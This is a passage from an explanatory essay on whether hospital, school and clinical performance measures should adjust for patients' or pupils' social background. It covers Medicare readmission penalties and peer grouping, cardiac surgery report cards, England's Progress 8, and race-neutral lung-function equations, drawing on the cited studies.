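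Medicare charges hospitals only for the part of a ratio above the benchmark, so a small change in the ratio can cause a much larger percentage change in the penalty. If halving the heart failure gap moved both groups of hospitals equally, the safety-net ratio would fall by about 1.4%, from 1.037 to 1.022, which a patient comparing hospitals could ignore. But the excess above 1, which matters to the hospital's finances, would fall by 40%, from 0.037 to 0.022.

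A high correlation between rankings can also hide changes in individual hospitals' positions. In *Evaluation of Changes in Veterans Affairs Medical Centers' Mortality Rates*, hospital rankings with and without socioeconomic adjustment correlated at 0.98 or more, yet about 12% of the hospitals moved from one fifth of the ranking to another. Most of these hospitals were near the middle, and their death rates had barely changed.

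Still, the $17 million saving would be modest, about 4% of the $428 million in readmission penalties that Medicare imposed in 2014 (Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams, 2015, *Patient Characteristics and Differences in Hospital Readmission Rates*). It would matter most to hospitals with thin margins.

The two studies also adjusted for different things. Chatterjee and Werner (2019), in *The hospital readmission reduction program and social risk*, attribute the contrast to the number of social factors, since the earlier study used only income. That is roughly right, although Bernheim's team also tried Medicaid status. PSQH's *Debate on Effects of Social Determinants on Hospital Readmissions Continues* reports a related complaint from America's Essential Hospitals, which represents safety-net hospitals, that postcode data are too coarse to capture the streets where some patients live. Bernheim told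 HealthLeaders that data on much smaller areas had given the same result. Bernheim's explanation was that Medicare already adjusts for illness, so if poor patients arrive sicker, that adjustment accounts for much of their disadvantage.

Joynt Maddox and colleagues' 2019 study considered both each patient's own neighbourhood and whether the hospital's patients as a whole came from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The second factor deserves the most suspicion because it describes the hospital, so its coefficient can come only from comparing hospitals. If hospitals in poor areas give worse care to everyone, adjusting for this factor removes some of the evidence of that worse care. The halved gap is therefore a good estimate of how such a formula would change penalties, but a weaker guide to how much of the gap hospitals did not cause.

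### Separating patients from hospitals

Barnett and colleagues tried to keep hospital quality out of their adjustment. They linked Medicare claims to a far more detailed national survey of older Americans and tested 29 characteristics that the standard adjustment leaves out. These included income, assets, education, memory, depression, difficulty with everyday tasks and contact with friends. Twenty-two of them predicted readmission even after the standard adjustment.

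They sorted hospitals into fifths by published readmission rate and included a term for each fifth in the model, for the same reason that other models include hospital fixed effects. If a characteristic is common at hospitals with bad care, a model without such terms could attribute the effects of the bad care to the characteristic. Terms for fifths are cruder than a term for every hospital because quality can still vary within a fifth, but the sample of 8,067 admissions across 1,896 hospitals had too few patients per hospital for anything finer.

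The difference in readmission between patients at the worst and best fifths of hospitals shrank as the researchers added information:

| Adjusted for | Difference in chance of readmission |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.86 points |
| Medicare's standard covariates | 4.41 points |
| Further claims data, including Medicaid and disability | 3.50 points |
| Survey data as well | 2.29 points |

The extra characteristics account for 48% of the difference that remains after Medicare's adjustment. The sample was small, and the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 3.33 points. Many of the 29 characteristics describe health more than social position, so the result does not mean that poverty explains half the gap.

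When the researchers instead added only an index of neighbourhood deprivation to the standard adjustment, the difference barely changed. This helps reconcile the earlier findings, because adding a neighbourhood average can have almost no effect on a model's results even when individual patients' circumstances matter a good deal. A null result from postcode data is therefore weak evidence that those circumstances are unimportant.

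Krumholz, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital-Readmission Risk*, compared the same patients' outcomes at different hospitals. They used a random half of Medicare's data to grade hospitals by readmission rate. In the other half, they found patients who had been admitted to two different hospitals within a year with similar diagnoses. A patient's income and education change little between the two stays, so a consistent difference in readmissions suggests that the hospital is the cause. The Hospitalist's *Readmission risk* reports that patients were readmitted more often after stays at the poorly graded hospitals. People who use two hospitals in a year are an unusual group, and their condition may have determined which one they went to second. But the result is hard to explain if readmission rates reflect only who the patients are.

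The two studies are compatible. Barnett and colleagues found that differences between patients explain about half of the gap that Medicare attributes to hospitals, so hospitals could still cause some of the rest.

*Social risk adjustment in the hospital readmissions reduction program* (Rogstad, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 studies of the penalty programme. In a newsletter of the same name, Teresa Rogstad (2022) reports that in ten of them social adjustment lowered readmission rates or penalties at safety-net hospitals, while hospitals with the fewest disadvantaged patients did worse or saw no change. The studies differed too much in patients and methods for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

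Four of the studies examined whether the worse results of safety-net hospitals were mainly due to the patients or the hospitals, and the evidence from three suggested the patients. Rogstad found two especially convincing because they used hospital fixed effects, and so adjusted for social risk without erasing differences in quality between hospitals. Rogstad also questions whether unadjusted public scores are transparent, since the scores may lead poor patients to believe wrongly that they would do better elsewhere.

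That is a strong argument about choosing between hospitals, but it does not extend to how well hospitals in general treat the poor. In a fixed-effects study, any difference between poor and other patients that hospitals have in common is attributed to "patient characteristics", even if it results from neglect. Barnett and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that suitable adjustment should not raise worries about lower standards, because it isolates the variation between hospitals that comes from quality. If standards are equally low at every hospital, they cause no variation between hospitals for the adjustment to isolate.

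### What peer grouping did to the penalties

Congress chose peer groups over adjustment. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification* measures the effect by applying the old and new rules to the same readmissions at 3,173 hospitals in fiscal 2019, the first year of the new rules. The old method would have penalised 2,509 hospitals (79%), and the new one penalised 2,381 (75%). Hospitals with the largest shares of poor patients gained most. Cher, Ryan and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, cite earlier findings that some hospitals' annual penalties fell by as much as $436,000, and that 14% of hospitals in the group with the most dually eligible patients, those with both Medicare and Medicaid, no longer paid a penalty.

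Two of the studies that Rogstad and colleagues reviewed found that combining peer groups with patient-level adjustment narrowed the differences further. Combining them makes sense as a way to redistribute money, but only patient-level adjustment can use comparisons between patients in the same hospital. Peer grouping removes the average difference between safety-net hospitals and others, whatever its cause, as its column in the second table shows.

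A drop in penalties at safety-net hospitals does not prove that the new rule is fairer. The analysis of fiscal 2019 calls the new distribution of penalties "more equitable", which is true if the extra readmissions at these hospitals came from patients' circumstances. But if some came from worse care, peer grouping reduced the penalties for that too.

### Which marker of poverty?

Medicare groups hospitals with their peers by dual eligibility, and a different marker would have favoured different hospitals. Matty, Heckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Hospitals That Care for a High Proportion of Patients*, tried seven definitions of social risk on 4,465 hospitals. Four were measures of the patient's postcode area: poverty, low education, unemployment and crowded housing. A fifth combined those four into an index. The other two were Medicaid coverage and Black race, which the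 researchers included as a proxy for exposure to racism.

For each of the seven definitions, they listed the tenth of hospitals with the highest share of such patients. About 31% of hospitals made at least one list. Of these, 45% were on only one list and fewer than 1% were on all seven. A looser cut-off would have produced more overlap, but the cut-off alone can't explain so much disagreement. Medicaid eligibility rules also differ by state, so two equally poor patients can be classified differently. Aswani and Roberts examine the limits of grouping by dual eligibility in more detail in *Social risk adjustment in the hospital readmission reduction program*.

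The term "safety-net hospital" has no standard definition, according to *Evaluating How Safety-Net Hospitals Are Identified*, and the choice of definition affects how well these hospitals appear to perform. Studies of safety-net hospitals may differ partly because they examined different hospitals.

A marker of poverty can also indicate illness. Cher and colleagues compared two sources of data on Medicare patients who had surgery in Michigan. In the insurance claims, dually eligible patients were 3.2 percentage points more likely to return to the hospital than other patients of the same age and sex having similar operations. Adjusting for the other illnesses in the claims reduced the difference to 2.2 points. The second source was a registry of details that nurses had extracted from medical records, including how independent patients were before surgery and how fit the surgical team judged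 them to be. In the registry, full clinical adjustment reduced the difference from 2.0 points to 0.6, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers suggest that dual eligibility may stand in for illness that the claims miss. They could not establish this firmly because the registry had only 1,608 dually eligible patients, and its margin of error reaches 2.2 points, the same as the estimate from claims. If they are right, a hospital's allowance for poverty is partly an allowance for frail patients, which few people would object to.

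Poverty may still contribute to the gap. People can arrive at hospital frail because they have been poor, and frailty is then a mediator between poverty and readmission. Someone judging the surgeon should adjust for frailty, since the surgeon did not cause it, but someone measuring how poverty affects patients should not.

The effect of adjustment also depends on the outcome measured. *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment* examines 23 hospitals. Adding those three factors changed the classification of five hospitals on 30-day readmission, three for the better and two for the worse, but changed none on seven-day readmission. Perhaps hospital care has more influence on readmission in the first week than in later weeks, when the patient's circumstances at home matter more. If so, a shorter window would reduce the need for social adjustment,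 but it would miss later readmissions that better planning could have prevented.

### Selection into Medicare Advantage

Medicare's adjustment misses other differences between patients besides poverty. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, looked at who leaves traditional Medicare for private Medicare Advantage plans. These plans tend to attract people who are healthier than their recorded diagnoses suggest. Where many people have joined, the patients left in traditional Medicare are sicker than their records suggest. Until recently, Medicare calculated readmission penalties using only these remaining patients, so hospitals in such areas appeared to have too many readmissions.

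Chopra and colleagues estimated how excess readmission ratios at 3,203 hospitals varied with the share of admissions covered by Medicare Advantage. They removed that association and recalculated the penalties for fiscal 2019 to 2022. Hospitals in the fifth with the smallest Medicare Advantage shares would have paid an average of $30,736 more a year, and those in the fifth with the largest shares would have paid $26,915 less. In total, about $284 million a year would have shifted between hospitals under the old rules and $297 million under peer grouping. That is more than half of all the penalties, and about four times the amount that shifted when peer groups were introduced.

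Dual eligibility is only modestly related to Medicare Advantage enrolment, so peer groups did not reduce the distortion. A method that accounts for one unmeasured difference between patients can miss a larger one. The ratios had changed by only 0.13% to 1.3% for the four conditions with a significant effect, which again shows how strongly the penalty formula amplifies small corrections.

This correction carries the same risk as adjusting for how poor a hospital's patients are overall. Medicare Advantage enrolment is also measured for the whole hospital, and if hospitals with high enrolment gave worse care, adjusting for enrolment would excuse that care. Chopra and colleagues tried to guard against this by comparing hospitals within the same county and controlling for size, teaching status and safety-net status. They do not claim that enrolment causes the extra readmissions.

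The fiscal 2027 penalties include Medicare Advantage patients for the first time, which should shrink the distortion. Chopra and colleagues expected this when Medicare proposed the change, but they warned that these patients' records are less complete than those of traditional Medicare patients, and that hospitals code their diagnoses differently.

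## What did leaving social variables out do to behaviour?

When researchers recalculate Medicare's penalties under another formula, they use readmissions that have already happened, and so assume that hospitals would have behaved the same way. But the two sides in the dispute disagreed mainly about behaviour. Opponents of adjustment expected a score without social variables to push hospitals to take better care of poor patients. Supporters expected it to drain money from the hospitals that treat those patients and to lead doctors and hospitals to avoid treating them.

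### How to test the two predictions

The cleanest test would randomly assign hospitals to one of two versions of the penalty, one adjusted for poverty and one not, with the same total sum at stake. Researchers would follow all the poor patients in each area for several years, including those whom no hospital admitted. Opponents of adjustment predict that poor patients will do better under the unadjusted version. Supporters predict that poor patients will do worse where hospitals lose money, or will have more trouble getting treatment. Both could happen at once, since a penalty might lead a hospital with money to spare to improve but badly weaken one without.

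Nobody seems to have compared institutions judged with social variables against similar ones judged without them. Medicare left poverty out of the readmission penalties for every hospital from the start, and later introduced peer groups everywhere in the same year. England also changed its school measures nationally. Most studies therefore compare hospitals that face a penalty with those that don't, or places that publish scores with those that don't. These comparisons can still count against a prediction. For example, if hospitals ignore the penalty, leaving poverty out of it cannot have made them improve.

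### Did hospitals respond to the readmission penalties?

Readmissions fell in the years around the start of the penalties. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, attributes two-thirds of the fall to hospitals' response and finds that deaths from heart attacks also fell. An earlier version of the paper puts the programme's effect at 5% fewer readmissions and 3% fewer deaths within 30 days. In the published paper, better care explains only about half of the decrease in readmissions, and hospitals choosing more carefully which returning patients to admit explains the rest. If emergency staff treat a returning patient and send them home, Medicare does not count the visit as a readmission.

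Gupta's method uses the fact that hospitals with many readmissions in 2006–07 were more likely to be penalised later. It assumes that, without penalties, readmissions would have changed in the same way at hospitals with high and low early rates. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, tested this assumption. For heart attack and heart failure, though not for pneumonia, the trends had already diverged before Medicare announced which hospitals would be penalised. They also found the implied effects hard to believe, because in their replication a penalty cut heart attack readmissions by 31%, while one common estimate is that only 27% of all readmissions are preventable.

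Their own test relies on the shape of the penalty. If R is a hospital's excess readmission ratio for a condition, then, up to the cap,

penalty = 0 when R ≤ 1, and k(R − 1) when R > 1

where k is a positive constant. The penalty starts to rise at R = 1, so if it makes hospitals reduce readmissions, the line that relates R to later readmissions should bend downwards at the same point. Ziedan and Kaestner looked at hospitals with a ratio below 1 on two of the three original conditions, so that only the third could bring a penalty. They found no statistically significant bend in 2012, 2013 or 2014. The nearest thing to one was for heart failure in 2014, when an extra 0.1 on the ratio went with a readmission rate about two percentage points lower.

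That is better evidence about the effect of the penalty's size than about the effect of the programme as a whole. The analysis covers only about a third of the penalised hospitals, and it would show no bend if hospitals on both sides of the penalty threshold had improved equally because they all feared future penalties. Gupta's estimate may well be too high, but a modest general response is still possible.

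Some of the fall in readmissions may also be due to a change in record-keeping. Ziedan and Kaestner cite research that attributes much of the decline after 2011 to a change in how electronic claims recorded patients' other illnesses. If patients look sicker in the records, a hospital's adjusted rate improves without any change in care.

Ziedan and Kaestner give several reasons why hospitals might not respond to the penalties. About two-thirds of readmissions within 30 days happen after the first week, when hospitals have less influence. In trials, no single measure has reliably prevented readmissions. Over the first five years, 53% of hospitals were penalised every year and 11% were never penalised. They think most hospitals know in advance whether they will be penalised, largely because of differences between patients that the formula omits, and so have little reason to change.

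If so, leaving out social variables weakened the incentive it was supposed to preserve. But the penalty grows with excess readmissions, up to a cap, and 1,910 of the 2,241 penalised hospitals in their data were below that cap in the first round. Most could therefore have saved money by preventing readmissions, even if they could not escape the penalty entirely.

Another Medicare programme, the Value-Based Payment Modifier, paid doctors' practices partly by results, and there too researchers could not find a response. Practices with 100 or more clinicians could gain or lose money, while those with 10 to 99 could only gain. Roberts, Zaslavsky and McWilliams (2017), in *The Value-Based Payment Modifier*, compared practices just above and just below each threshold and found no significant difference in avoidable hospital admissions, readmissions, spending or deaths.

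Adjusting for patient characteristics that Medicare had left out narrowed the differences between practices with the most and the fewest poor or sick patients by 9.2% to 67.9%. Practices with disadvantaged patients therefore risked losing money over differences that Medicare's formula had missed, without any measurable benefit to patients. The incentives were weak, however, and stronger ones might have had more effect.

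### Black and white patients under the penalties

A programme can leave the average rate unchanged and still change the gap between groups. Chaiyachati, Qi and Werner (2018), in *Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates*, followed 58.2 million hospital stays by Black and white Medicare patients from 2007 to 2015. They adjusted for illness and dual eligibility and compared patients within the same hospital. Subtracting the white readmission rate from the Black one gives these gaps, in percentage points:

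| | Safety-net hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Spring 2010, after Congress created the penalties | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Autumn 2012, when the penalties began | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Late summer 2015 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

At safety-net hospitals, the gap nearly closed before the first penalties, then widened by about half a point. After 2012, it held steady for the three conditions that Medicare penalised and grew only for the other conditions, which account for 86.5% of hospital stays. Chaiyachati and colleagues suggest that hospitals short of money moved staff and services towards the conditions that affected their penalties.

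The pattern gives some support to both predictions. The gap narrowed while hospitals were expecting penalties and widened once they had to pay them. But it also narrowed for conditions that carried no penalty, so something else may have been helping Black patients between 2010 and 2012. The later widening is hard to distinguish statistically from the slow drift before 2010. And every hospital in the study faced a penalty that ignored poverty, so the gap might have moved the same way under a penalty that adjusted for it.

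Safety-net hospitals do not seem to have fallen behind other hospitals on readmissions for the penalised conditions. According to *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals*, their heart attack and heart failure readmissions changed about as much as other hospitals' did between 2009–10 and 2014–16, and their pneumonia readmissions fell slightly more. This is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts for those patients, but it cannot rule out harm to other patients.

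A later analysis is more pessimistic about the long run. In BIDMC's *Pay-for-Performance Programs May Only Exacerbate Pre-Existing Disparities, Analysis Finds* (2024), a press release from a Boston hospital, lead researcher Ashley Kyalwazi says that national programmes disproportionately penalise hospitals with many Black patients, and that taking money from hospitals already short of it has widened disparities "in some circumstances".

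### When hospitals changed peer groups

Peer grouping tests the question more directly, because a hospital that changes groups faces a new benchmark whether or not its care has changed. Aswani and Roberts studied 3,119 hospitals, 8.8% of which changed groups between 2019 and 2020. Hospitals that moved to a group with fewer dually eligible patients, and so faced a tougher benchmark, had 2020 penalties averaging 0.096 percentage points higher than those of hospitals that stayed in the same group. Hospitals that moved to a group with more of these patients had penalties about 0.06 points lower, though this difference could be due to chance. Readmission rates did not show corresponding changes.

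Aswani and Roberts consider this a fault in the penalty, since a hospital can pay more simply because its mix of patients has crossed a threshold. One year is too short to tell whether a tougher standard makes hospitals improve. Medicare calculated each year's ratio from three years of earlier admissions, so the two years' figures share most of their data, and even a quick improvement would barely have shown.

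Peer groups also left in place part of the old penalty for treating poor patients. Within a single group, the share of dually eligible patients varied by as much as 69 percentage points, and each extra point was associated with a readmission rate 0.01 points higher relative to the group's median. By that estimate, a hospital whose share was 50 points higher than another's in its group would have a readmission rate half a point higher against the same benchmark. Hospitals in states with higher Medicaid income limits were also more likely to be in the groups with easier benchmarks.

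Karen Joynt Maddox and two colleagues hoped that lower penalties would free money for better care. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, quotes their suggestion that high penalties had "impeded hospitals' efforts to reduce readmissions". That is plausible, but their study estimated how much hospitals would save under peer grouping and did not observe how hospitals used the money.

The question remains open in newer programmes. *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care* describes considerable debate over whether social adjustment helps or hinders efforts to close gaps, and suggests comparing payment methods. Doctors' groups with many patients on Massachusetts's Medicaid scheme told the researchers that they preferred adjusted measures, under which they would also be better placed to earn bonuses.

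### Did surgeons turn risky patients away?

The best evidence that scores can lead doctors to avoid patients comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass operations, and it added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" adjusted for how ill patients were, using clinical data more detailed than the summaries hospitals file when patients leave. The adjustment was supposed to protect surgeons who took difficult cases.

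Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) explain in *Is More Information Better?* why surgeons might avoid such cases anyway. A surgeon can often see how severe a patient's diabetes is, while the data may record only that the patient has it. A weak surgeon may do nearly as well as a good one on healthy patients, and so has a reason to prefer them. Even if the adjustment were right on average, a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation.

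Earlier studies had found that death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell once the report cards appeared. But they counted only people who had the operation, and surgeons can lower that rate by refusing the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues instead followed elderly people admitted with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. Hospitals have little choice about admitting heart attack patients, who need emergency care. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

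Illness severity among bypass patients in the two states, measured by hospital spending in the previous year, fell by 2.4% to 5.3% relative to other states. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients. Heart attack patients' chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, but only for healthier patients, who gained no clear benefit from the extra operations. Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points.

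The cards did some good, because more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. The data end in 1994, so they cannot show whether surgeons later became less cautious.

In surveys taken after the report cards came out, 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said they were reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, and 67% in New York said they had refused at least one such patient in the previous year. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes these figures from a review by Rachel Werner and David Asch. Some refusals may have been good medicine, since surgery is not always the best treatment for a very sick person.

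Doctors who believe that Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to die may avoid them too. *Racial profiling* (2005) compares how often heart attack patients had bypass surgery before and after New York's first report card. White patients had been more likely to have the operation than Black and Hispanic patients, and the gap widened immediately after the card appeared. The gap did not widen significantly in the comparison states, and New York's gaps in two other heart procedures did not change relative to those states. Over time, New York's gap in bypass surgery returned to roughly its earlier size.

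If surgeons were treating race as a sign of risk that the clinical data missed, adjusting for race would have given them less reason to refuse Black patients. It would also have counted any excess deaths among those patients as expected. Neither study compares a card that adjusted for race or income with one that did not, so they cannot show how many refusals adjustment would have prevented.

*Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities*, published by the Commonwealth Fund, describes more hopeful findings by Dana Mukamel and colleagues, who thought New York's report cards could help minority patients reach better surgeons. These findings are compatible with those of the 2005 study because Mukamel's team studied which surgeon operates on a patient, while the 2005 study examined whether a patient has an operation at all.

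Doctors do not always respond to a score by choosing healthier patients. *A pain relieving reimbursement program?* reports that after the Stockholm region introduced a value-based payment programme, the share of surgical patients with other illnesses rose, and so did the share born outside Europe. But patients treated after the change also had higher incomes than those treated before, so poorer people may have lost access.

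Medicare's readmission penalties may have led to less avoidance of patients than the surgical report cards did. Ziedan and Kaestner cite earlier work by Ziedan, who found no evidence that hospitals' mix of patients changed with their penalty status. Most bypass operations are planned, which gives surgeons time to refuse a patient, but a hospital has much less choice when someone arrives with a heart attack.

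### English schools with and without the adjustment

The government in England used to adjust school scores for pupils' backgrounds with a measure called contextual value added, which compared pupils' exam results with those of pupils who had similar earlier results and backgrounds. In 2010 a new coalition government decided to drop it. Ministers said the measure entrenched "low aspirations for children because of their background", as quoted by FFT Education Datalab, a research group that works with school data.

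The old measure also created a bad incentive. It set lower expected results for pupils with special educational needs, and schools had some say in which pupils received that label. FFT Education Datalab points out that a school could lower its benchmark by giving the label to too many pupils.

Since 2016 the government's main measure has been Progress 8, which uses the national exams that pupils sit at 15 or 16. A pupil's score is

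Progress 8 = result across eight subjects − average result of pupils with the same test scores at the end of primary school

A school's score is the average for its pupils, in grades per subject, adjusted only for earlier attainment. The government treated schools clearly below −0.5 as underperforming and scrutinised them more closely, while schools with the highest scores were exempt from routine inspection the following year.

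Leckie and Goldstein's *The importance of adjusting for pupil background in school value-added models* (2019) compared the progress of pupils with the same earlier results. Pupils who had recently been eligible for free school meals, a marker of poverty, made 0.43 grades less progress per subject than others. Pupils who spoke English as an additional language made 0.48 grades more progress than native speakers. Progress 8 adjusts for neither difference, so it most disadvantages schools in poor areas where nearly everyone grew up speaking English. Of the 100 such schools identified in Tes' *The ‘impossible situation’ of Progress 8 in white, working-class schools* (2025), only seven had a positive score.

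Leckie and Goldstein recalculated the 2016 scores of 3,098 schools, adding pupils' age, gender, ethnicity, language, special needs, free-meal eligibility and neighbourhood deprivation. Average progress changed markedly for some groups of schools:

| Schools | Progress 8 | With adjustment for background |
|---|---|---|
| London | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| North East England | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Grammar schools, which select by entrance exam | +0.33 | +0.24 |
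| Sponsored academies, which usually replace failing schools | −0.15 | −0.04 |

Nearly a fifth of schools moved at least 500 places in the national ranking, and 110 moved more than 1,000. Of the 303 schools in the lowest band, 123 left it, while 16 others entered because their pupils had advantages that the official score ignored. The extra covariates raised the share of variation explained in individual results only from 57% to 62%, but, as with hospital penalties, this small improvement had large consequences for institutions near a threshold.

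Adjustment can lower the scores of schools with disadvantaged pupils, because it sets a higher benchmark for groups that usually make fast progress. London schools teach many poor pupils, but they did worse after adjustment because they also teach many pupils from these groups. The score of England's only state-funded Sikh secondary school fell from +0.34 to −0.19, because its pupils were mostly Indian and Indian pupils do well nationally.

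Adjustment can also make inequity look normal. Gypsy and Roma pupils score 0.64 grades per subject below pupils with the same earlier results, and Irish Traveller pupils score 1.04 grades below. After adjustment for ethnicity, a school's score does not drop if its Traveller pupils fall behind by the usual amount. Leckie and Goldstein's model also has no separate term for each school, so, as with hospitals, the adjustment for background can absorb some of the schools' own effect. Leckie and Goldstein kept the government's simple method so that the scores would be comparable, but they prefer multilevel models, partly because these reduce the problem.

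### Does adjustment excuse weak schools?

Nick Gibb, the schools minister when Progress 8 began, told Tes that the low scores of schools in poor white areas showed "a very real issue" and a need for better teaching. He argued that including more context in the measure would mean expecting less of the children. Tim Leunig, the economist who devised the measure, warned against changing it to "sweep those consequences under the carpet".

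Leckie and Goldstein think the government's position is inconsistent. Poor pupils are already behind when they start secondary school, and Progress 8 allows for that by adjusting for earlier results. They argue that if allowing for poverty lowers aspirations, allowing for low earlier attainment should too.

Adjusting for earlier results differs from adjusting for poverty, however. A secondary school cannot have caused a pupil's test results at age 11, so adjusting for them removes a gap that existed before the school had any influence. Adjusting for poverty can remove a gap that the school helped to create, because the school may help to cause slow progress after that age. But families, neighbourhoods and public spending also affect progress between 11 and 16, and the school's share cannot be determined from a low score, which is a difficulty for Gibb's side. Leckie and Goldstein recommend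 publishing adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side, and make the same recommendation in a University of Bristol policy briefing, *The Government’s Progress 8 school performance measure*.

A low score can make a school worse. Jon Andrews of the Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, told Tes that schools labelled as underperforming find it harder to recruit teachers and attract pupils. Leckie and Goldstein point to a two-year rise in pupil exclusions, which figures in government partly attributed to schools protecting their results. Adjusted scores would still give schools some reason to remove weak pupils, because a pupil who does worse than similar pupils lowers the school's score with or without adjustment.

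No study seems to have established whether poor pupils learned more or less because ministers dropped the adjustment. Leckie and Goldstein found very little research showing that score-based accountability of any kind improves learning. The government tends to change the rules for all schools at once, which leaves researchers without comparison schools. Comparing poor pupils' results before and after contextual value added would also pick up the effects of other reforms. The ministers' claim that adjustment entrenched low aspirations is therefore still unproven, as is the claim that removing it harmed poor pupils.

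Progress 8 depends on primary-school tests that were cancelled because of the pandemic, so the government did not publish it for 2025 or 2026. The Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance measures and Targeted RISE extension* (2026), a consultation open from 23 February to 4 May, proposed changing which subjects count, improving how the measures recognise pupils with low earlier attainment, and extending support to schools with low achievement. Its summary does not include a general adjustment for pupils' backgrounds. A modified Progress 8 is due in summer 2027, according to FFT Education Datalab.

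One of the new measures makes a limited allowance for background. For pupils with low earlier attainment, it would calculate progress over their best three subjects, best four and so on up to eight, and keep the highest score. For those who speak English as an additional language, it would also use the primary maths result alone when that is higher than the average of reading and maths. Their primary reading scores may understate what they can do, and a higher starting point reduces the progress they appear to make later.

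FFT Education Datalab tried the measure on data from 2023/24. It narrowed the differences between groups a little, but schools' scores correlated at 0.97 with the existing scores for the same pupils. The researchers thought this was little gain for so much extra complexity, and that scores adjusted for background would work better. They also saw a slight risk that schools would stop recording pupils as speakers of English as an additional language, to keep the expected results low. The government could prevent this by using the language status recorded at the end of primary school, which secondary schools don't control.

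## What happens when a medical formula treats an unequal outcome as normal?

Doctors use formulas to decide whether a patient is ill enough to need treatment or deserve compensation, and some of these formulas include the patient's race. Like an adjusted hospital score, such a formula can make worse health caused by pollution, poverty or poor care look normal.

Medicine has begun to abandon such formulas. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight that specialists have revised since 2020 to leave out race. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties moving the same way. But race improves some medical forecasts, and removing it from those can leave the same patients without care they need.

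### One breath, two lung formulas

A common lung test measures FEV1, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second. Healthy lungs vary with age, sex and height, so doctors divide the result by the volume they would expect:

percent of predicted = 100 × measured volume ÷ predicted volume

Researchers calculate the predicted volume by testing healthy non-smokers and averaging the results for each age, sex and height. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations that also used separate averages by race. The Black volunteers had smaller average volumes than the white ones, so the equations predict a smaller volume for a Black patient. The group's 2022 equations, GLI Global, use the same data but combine the racial groups into a single average.

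Take a Black man and a white man of the same age and height who both blow out 2.7 litres. The predicted volumes here are illustrative:

| Patient and formula | Predicted volume | Measured volume | Percent of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, race-specific | 3.3 litres | 2.7 litres | 82% |
| White man, race-specific | 3.9 litres | 2.7 litres | 69% |
| Either man, race-neutral | 3.7 litres | 2.7 litres | 73% |

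Doctors usually treat 80% or more as normal, so the race-specific formula classes the Black man as healthy and the white man as ill. Suppose both are veterans with a lung condition from their service. On this figure alone, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) would give the Black man no disability rating and the white man 30%. With the race-neutral formula, both would get 10%. The Black man's drop of nine points is realistic, because *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* finds average drops of about 7 to 11 points among Black people who smoke.

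Which result is right depends on why the Black volunteers averaged less. Some of the difference may be harmless, for example if people of the same height have different body proportions. But the volunteers counted as healthy because they had no known lung disease, and some may have had undiagnosed damage. If Black volunteers had more of this damage, the race-specific average includes its effect. Local growth charts raise the same problem when they make stunted children look normal.

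*Prenatal exposure to ambient fine particulate matter and child lung function* scored 675 American children with both race-specific and race-neutral equations. Their average FEV1 was 1.66 litres. On average, they scored 0.30 standard deviations above the expected value with the race-specific equations and 0.42 below it with the race-neutral ones. Choosing between the equations is awkward in a study of air pollution, because a race-specific norm may already include some of the harm that researchers are looking for.

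### What changes when race leaves the lung formula

In *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Diao and colleagues projected what would happen if the whole United States switched to GLI Global. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024) quotes Diao as expecting changes for "a pretty large swath of the US population". The team's main projections were:

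| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volumes without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lung results too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

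The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job. The disability figures are also uncertain, and the VA has questioned them. But hospital records show a change in the same direction. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the switch raised the number of Black patients classified as having restriction, an abnormally small lung volume, by nearly 40%.

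The two formulas predict illness almost equally well, so predictive accuracy doesn't settle which one to use. Diao's team compared them on breathing symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and deaths. For each outcome, the team calculated the chance that a randomly chosen person who had it would have a lower lung score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. The two formulas never differed by more than about one percentage point.

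Overall accuracy can stay the same while millions of people change category because it averages over every possible cut-off, while doctors and pension officials use only one or two. Removing race from the formula moves many Black patients below those cut-offs, which catches more real disease but also raises more false alarms. It has the opposite effect for white and Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy therefore can't be used to decide where the normal range ends.

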